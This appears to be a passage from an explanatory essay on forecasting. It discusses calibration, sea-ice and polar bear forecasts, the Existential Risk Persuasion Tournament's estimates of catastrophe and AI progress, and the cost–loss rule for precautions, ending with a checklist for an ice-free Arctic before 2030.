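Ben is calibrated, meaning that events he calls 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time. Dev is also calibrated if nine of his ten 90 percent forecasts and five of his ten 50 percent forecasts came true. Dev scores better because he could also tell which years the event was more likely in. Calibration alone takes little skill, since anyone who knows the long-run frequency can achieve it by giving that number every time.

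The Outlook's early entrants were badly calibrated. Of the forecasts made in July 2012 and July 2013, 31 included a range, and the result fell outside 24 of those ranges. The entrants calculated their ranges in different ways, but even if every range had been meant to contain the result just half the time, only 15 or 16 should have missed. However, all 31 forecasts were for the same two unusual Septembers, so they amount to far fewer than 31 independent tests.

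The Brier score is much less useful for rare disasters. If one person gives a catastrophe a 1 percent chance and another gives it 6 percent, and it doesn't happen, they score 0.0001 and 0.0036, which both look excellent. Telling which person forecasts better would take dozens of similar risks, and there are none for the end of civilisation.

### What a short-range record is worth

Rode and Fischbeck advised scientists to earn trust by making small, frequent predictions that the public can check. The Sea Ice Outlook shows why this helps. Wadhams's forecast for September 2015 proved wrong within three months, and his colleagues could see it. One forecaster predicted 1.0 million square kilometres of ice for 2010, when 4.9 million remained. Without the Outlook, people who expected an imminent collapse could have kept naming later years without ever being clearly wrong about the current year.

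Success over one season is much weaker evidence about forecasts for decades ahead. A summer forecast made in June depends on the ice's thickness, the water's temperature and the coming weather, while a forecast for 2050 depends on how much carbon dioxide people emit and how strongly the ice responds. Bushuk and colleagues report that the starting conditions are useful for only one to three years, even in idealised tests where the model is perfect. A model could therefore forecast every summer well and still have the wrong response to greenhouse gases.

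Failure at seasonal forecasting doesn't discredit a climate model's long-term projections. We can predict that July will be warmer than January even though we can't forecast the weather for a particular day next July.

Small predictions are most useful when they test the same reasoning as the main forecast. Someone who expects thin ice to trigger a collapse should predict what will happen after the next winter of unusually thin ice. Someone who expects each tonne of carbon dioxide to melt a certain amount of ice could predict the loss over the next ten years, with a range that allows for natural variation.

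### An audit of polar bear forecasts

Readers can judge a forecast before its outcome is known by examining how it was made. J. Scott Armstrong, a forecasting specialist at the University of Pennsylvania, did this with Kesten Green and Willie Soon in *Polar Bear Population Forecasts: A Public-Policy Forecasting Audit* (2008).

In 2007, USGS wrote nine reports to help the US government decide whether to list the polar bear as a threatened species. Their central forecast was that the loss of summer ice would eliminate about two thirds of the world's polar bears by the middle of this century. Armstrong and his co-authors audited the two most relevant reports against a list of 140 general principles, such as using several independent experts and comparing a new method with a simple one. They judged that 116 of these applied to the main report. By their count, the report followed 17, clearly or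 apparently broke 73, and gave too little information to rate the other 26.

Their main objections were:

- The forecast relied on climate models, which they considered invalid for predicting regional sea ice.
- One polar bear expert had supplied the judgements on which the main model was built.
- The second report projected the bears' numbers in the southern Beaufort Sea, north of Alaska, for up to a century from only five years of data.

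They thought the bear population was more likely to grow a little and then level off.

Steven Amstrup, the lead author of the main report, and six colleagues replied in 2009. They defended the climate models and argued that the auditors had misunderstood Arctic biology and the mathematics. For instance, they said the Beaufort Sea study had used five years of data to estimate how survival and breeding depended on the ice, then applied that relationship to projections of future ice, rather than extending a five-year trend. They also called the 140 principles too vague and subjective to serve as a test.

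Nearly two decades later, the auditors' sweeping dismissal of climate models looks wrong. The models' projections of global temperature have been fairly accurate, and summer ice is still far below its 1980s level. But the auditors' doubts about predictions of the ice in any particular decade were reasonable, since models showed it shrinking too slowly before 2007 and most have shown it shrinking too fast since.

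The complaint about relying on one expert has also held up. Amstrup and his co-authors had called their model a first version that needed other specialists' judgement. The criticism of the five years of data was partly right. The method was better than the auditors claimed, but five years is a short period for estimating how bears respond to ice. Later research found that the southern Beaufort Sea population fell sharply in the middle of that decade and then stabilised for several years, even though the ice stayed low.

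Bear counts so far don't settle the dispute. Surveys of western Hudson Bay counted about 840 bears in 2016 and about 620 in 2021. In the Chukchi Sea, between Alaska and Russia, bears were still healthy when researchers estimated their numbers in 2016, despite heavy ice loss. These findings don't fit either a uniform decline or general growth well, and the date for the forecast loss of two thirds is still decades away.

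Amstrup and his colleagues were right that counting broken principles is a poor way to measure a forecast's quality. It gives a trivial fault the same weight as a fatal one, and the auditors did not show that forecasts with low marks fail more often. Individual principles can still be useful; for example, a warning about thin data would have applied to both the nine data points behind the date for Glacier National Park and the 12 years of data behind Maslowski's date of 2016.

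### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American organisation that studies prediction, asked 169 people to estimate the risk of global catastrophe. About half were experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war, climate change and pandemics. The rest were superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier contests on short-range questions.

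The tournament ran from June to October in four stages. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains that it rewarded both accuracy and arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants first forecast alone, then worked in teams made up only of their own group, then joined mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be scored in time to award prizes, the organisers also paid people for correctly predicting other participants' answers to the distant questions.

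The median estimates for events by 2100 were:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10% of people die within five years | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction, from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |

Extinction here included any fall in the human population to below 5,000. Participants were paid to argue for months, but the gap between the groups hardly narrowed. The experts may have been more worried partly because people who already fear such risks are more likely to study them.

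In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, researchers from the institute checked forecasts on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by 2025. Overall, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did much better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did worse than two simple rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, though it still didn't beat the trend rule. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, the result is very similar to that of the Sea Ice Outlook.

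The biggest surprises were in AI. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

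On the Olympiad question, scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts 0.84, both close to the worst possible. Both groups underestimated the technology in that question, but they overestimated carbon capture, predicting that machines would take at least 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, when the real figure was 0.01 million.

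Participants made these AI forecasts before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and AI has since advanced well beyond the results in the table. The best models now score so highly on MATH and MMLU that these tests barely distinguish between them.

Across all the participants, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and how high they put the long-term risks. So the fact that the experts were less wrong about AI's progress doesn't show that they were right to be more worried. The four AI results also aren't four independent tests, since the same advance in language models was behind all of them.

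Faster progress is still a good reason to redo the 2022 estimates. It weakens the argument that the risk is low because powerful AI is far away, but not the argument that powerful AI will be controllable, because high scores in mathematics don't test that. The next large group of questions will have answers in 2030.

### When a small risk justifies a precaution

A decision-maker often has to act on a probability that nobody can verify. The cost–loss rule, which meteorologists have used for about a century, says when a precaution is worth its price. Without the precaution, the expected loss is the probability *p* multiplied by *L*, the loss that the precaution would have prevented. The precaution costs *C* whether or not the disaster comes. It therefore pays on average if:

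*p > C ÷ L*

The volunteers who decided each night whether to treat icy roads faced this choice. In an invented example, a dam owner faces it too. The dam has a 2 percent chance of failing. A failure would cause $500 million of damage, and a repair would prevent $400 million of that. If the repair costs $6 million, the ratio of cost to avoidable loss is 1.5 percent, which is lower than the chance of failure, so the owner should pay for it. If the repair costs $10 million, the ratio is 2.5 percent, and the repair is too expensive.

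At a 2 percent risk, a precaution is worth up to one fiftieth of the loss it would prevent. In 49 cases out of 50, the dam would have held anyway and critics could call the warning a false alarm, but the owners would still have been right to act.

A common mistake is to value a precaution by the whole expected loss instead of the part it would prevent. If a precaution only reduces the risk of a disaster from 2 percent to 1.9 percent, it is worth a thousandth of the loss the disaster would cause, not a fiftieth.

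When the possible loss has no limit, the rule justifies any cost to avoid any probability above zero, however flimsy the evidence. Even a finite loss can produce a similar result. If each of 8 billion lives is valued at $10 million, similar to the values American regulators use, extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion. Removing a 2 percent risk of it would be worth $1.6 quadrillion, more than ten times what the world produces in a year.

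No government could follow that advice, and it would soon lead to contradictory policies. One person might claim that solar geoengineering is the only way to prevent a climate catastrophe, and another that it would cause one. If both possible losses are unlimited, the rule requires unlimited spending both to deploy geoengineering and to stop it.

Martin Weitzman showed in 2009 that under certain assumptions about extreme warming, the expected loss from climate change is infinite and ordinary cost–benefit analysis no longer works. William Nordhaus replied that this result requires special assumptions, including that losing almost all consumption is infinitely bad.

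The rule is still useful for large risks despite this objection, but the probability must come from evidence rather than from the size of the feared loss, and a precaution has to compete with other uses of the same money, including protection against other disasters. A 2 percent estimate based on measurements deserves action that a one-in-a-billion guess does not, even if the guess is about a far larger loss.

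### A checklist for an ice-free day before 2030

Forecasting whether the Arctic will have an ice-free day before 2030 is good practice, because the outcome will be known in three years. Here are seven questions to ask about the forecast.

1. *What has to happen, and by when?* On at least one day by the end of 2029, NSIDC's figure for Arctic sea ice extent has to be below 1 million square kilometres, whatever happens to emissions. Three summers remain.

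2. *What does a simple rule predict?* The trend since 1979 leads to a September average of about 3.9 million square kilometres in 2029, and the lowest day would be perhaps 0.2 million below that. The ice would have to fall another 2.7 million, about five times its typical departure from the trend. If the ice instead stays near its average since 2007, the gap is even larger.

3. *Could something make it happen faster?* Yes, since climate models contain rapid losses that no straight line would predict. But in Heuzé and Jahn's 366 simulations, only one went from a year like 2023 to an ice-free day within three years. They also used ice area, an easier test than extent.

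4. *How have similar forecasts done?* Every forecast of an ice-free summer by 2020 or earlier failed. Climate models have a better record, but they have erred in both directions, so their rarest outcomes are only a rough guide.

5. *Is there important new evidence?* In March 2026 the volume of Arctic ice was the lowest on record for the time of year and about 15 percent lower than two years before, according to ICCI's *2026 Arctic Sea Ice Maximum Among Lowest on Record* (2026). That sounds ominous, but the September minimum was ordinary. Stroeve and colleagues had found that March volume and September extent are correlated mainly because both have been declining, so a low volume in one winter should raise the estimate only slightly.

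6. *What would show soon that the estimate is too low?* The ice would almost certainly have to break the 2012 record before it could disappear. It has failed to do so for 14 years in a row, and Laplace's rule turns that into a chance of about 6 percent for 2027. A new record by a wide margin would be a reason to start again from the first question.

7. *What would anyone do differently?* Very little. Emissions cuts made now would hardly change the ice by 2029, so the case for them has to rest on later decades.

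The answers to the second and third questions matter most, and they suggest a probability of about 0.3 percent. This figure is a judgement, because the simulations are not a fair sample of possible futures. By the cost–loss rule, a shipping company or coastal town should prepare specifically for an ice-free day this decade only if preparing costs less than about 0.3 percent of the loss it would avoid.
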